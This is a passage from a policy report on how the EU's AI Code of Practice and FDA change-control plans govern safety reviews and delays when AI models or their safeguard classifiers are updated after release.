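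Rules can add weeks to both retraining and targeted fixes. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which pose what the Act calls systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report before they put such a model on the market. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would fail.

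After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer. If the company's own change triggers an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the report before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says the full process is required before a significant update of an existing model.

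Changing a model's safeguards can trigger the same duties as changing its weights. The code counts both filtering a model's inputs and outputs and fine-tuning it to refuse as safety measures, and it counts copies of a model with different safeguards as different versions. Its examples of when to update the report do not include a changed classifier, but the general test covers that change if the company's justification relied on the classifier. The test would probably apply to typical repairs as follows.

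| Change after release | Must the company update its safety report? |
|---|---|
| Post-training that materially raises dangerous capabilities | Yes, before release |
| Post-training that changes only the model's tone | Probably not, if tests find no material change in risk |
| A weaker classifier in an area where the justification relied on it | Yes, before release |
| A classifier that only blocks more requests | Probably not, though the incident that prompted it may require an update |
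| A narrower classifier that still blocks the dangerous requests | Probably not, if tests support the claim |

Anthropic's narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 would belong in the last row if it caught at least as many dangerous requests as the old one, and in the third row if it missed many more. A company therefore has to test the classifier to find out which duties apply. The code requires companies to test how safeguards hold up under attack whenever the decision to release depends on those safeguards.

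Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluators to design, run and analyse these tests for most risks and methods. If retraining triggers the full process, a company should therefore expect a delay of about a month. Running a temporary patch during that month adds $500,000 to the cost in the original example and moves the break-even point from six months to seven. A stricter classifier that doesn't trigger the process can go into service immediately.

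Two provisions make small updates cheaper. The company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, and it may skip outside evaluation if the new version is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. To skip it, the company must not foresee any materially different danger, and the new version must not score higher on relevant capability tests, except for minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. A small retraining run that only made a model refuse more attacks could qualify, but a major update that also made it better at biology probably could not.

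The code's introduction also says that removing a biological danger without losing useful medical abilities takes more technical effort than a less precise method. Anthropic's slow replacement of Fable 5's biology classifier fits this.

### Planned changes to medical devices

American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer pay much of the regulatory cost in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of a device that uses AI can agree future changes with the US Food and Drug Administration when it first applies to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

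- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the agency has approved the plan, the maker can carry out each change without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, the maker of a program that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it every six months on images from new machines. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable accuracy. The maker would still have to test each update this way, but would not have to wait for a separate review.

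The legal basis for these plans is a law that Congress passed in December 2022. The FDA's 2024 guidance, which a 2025 version replaced, explains that a plan can cover both manual updates and those that software makes automatically. Plans are meant for changes that would otherwise need a new application, generally because they could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers record smaller changes internally, and makers of devices that need the strictest approval also report them to the FDA periodically.

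*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that planned changes must generally keep the device within its intended use. A maker could not, for example, use an approved plan to turn a program that reads chest X-rays into a general medical adviser. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also covers labelling and quality controls, so an approved plan does not remove all the paperwork.

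Here too, whether a change needs a new application depends on its effect, not on whether it alters the weights. Changing a filter so that the device stops reporting some possible tumours could affect patients as much as retraining the model. The maker could include such a change in its plan only if it had foreseen the need, so a plan agreed in advance is most useful for routine retraining and much less useful for unexpected faults.
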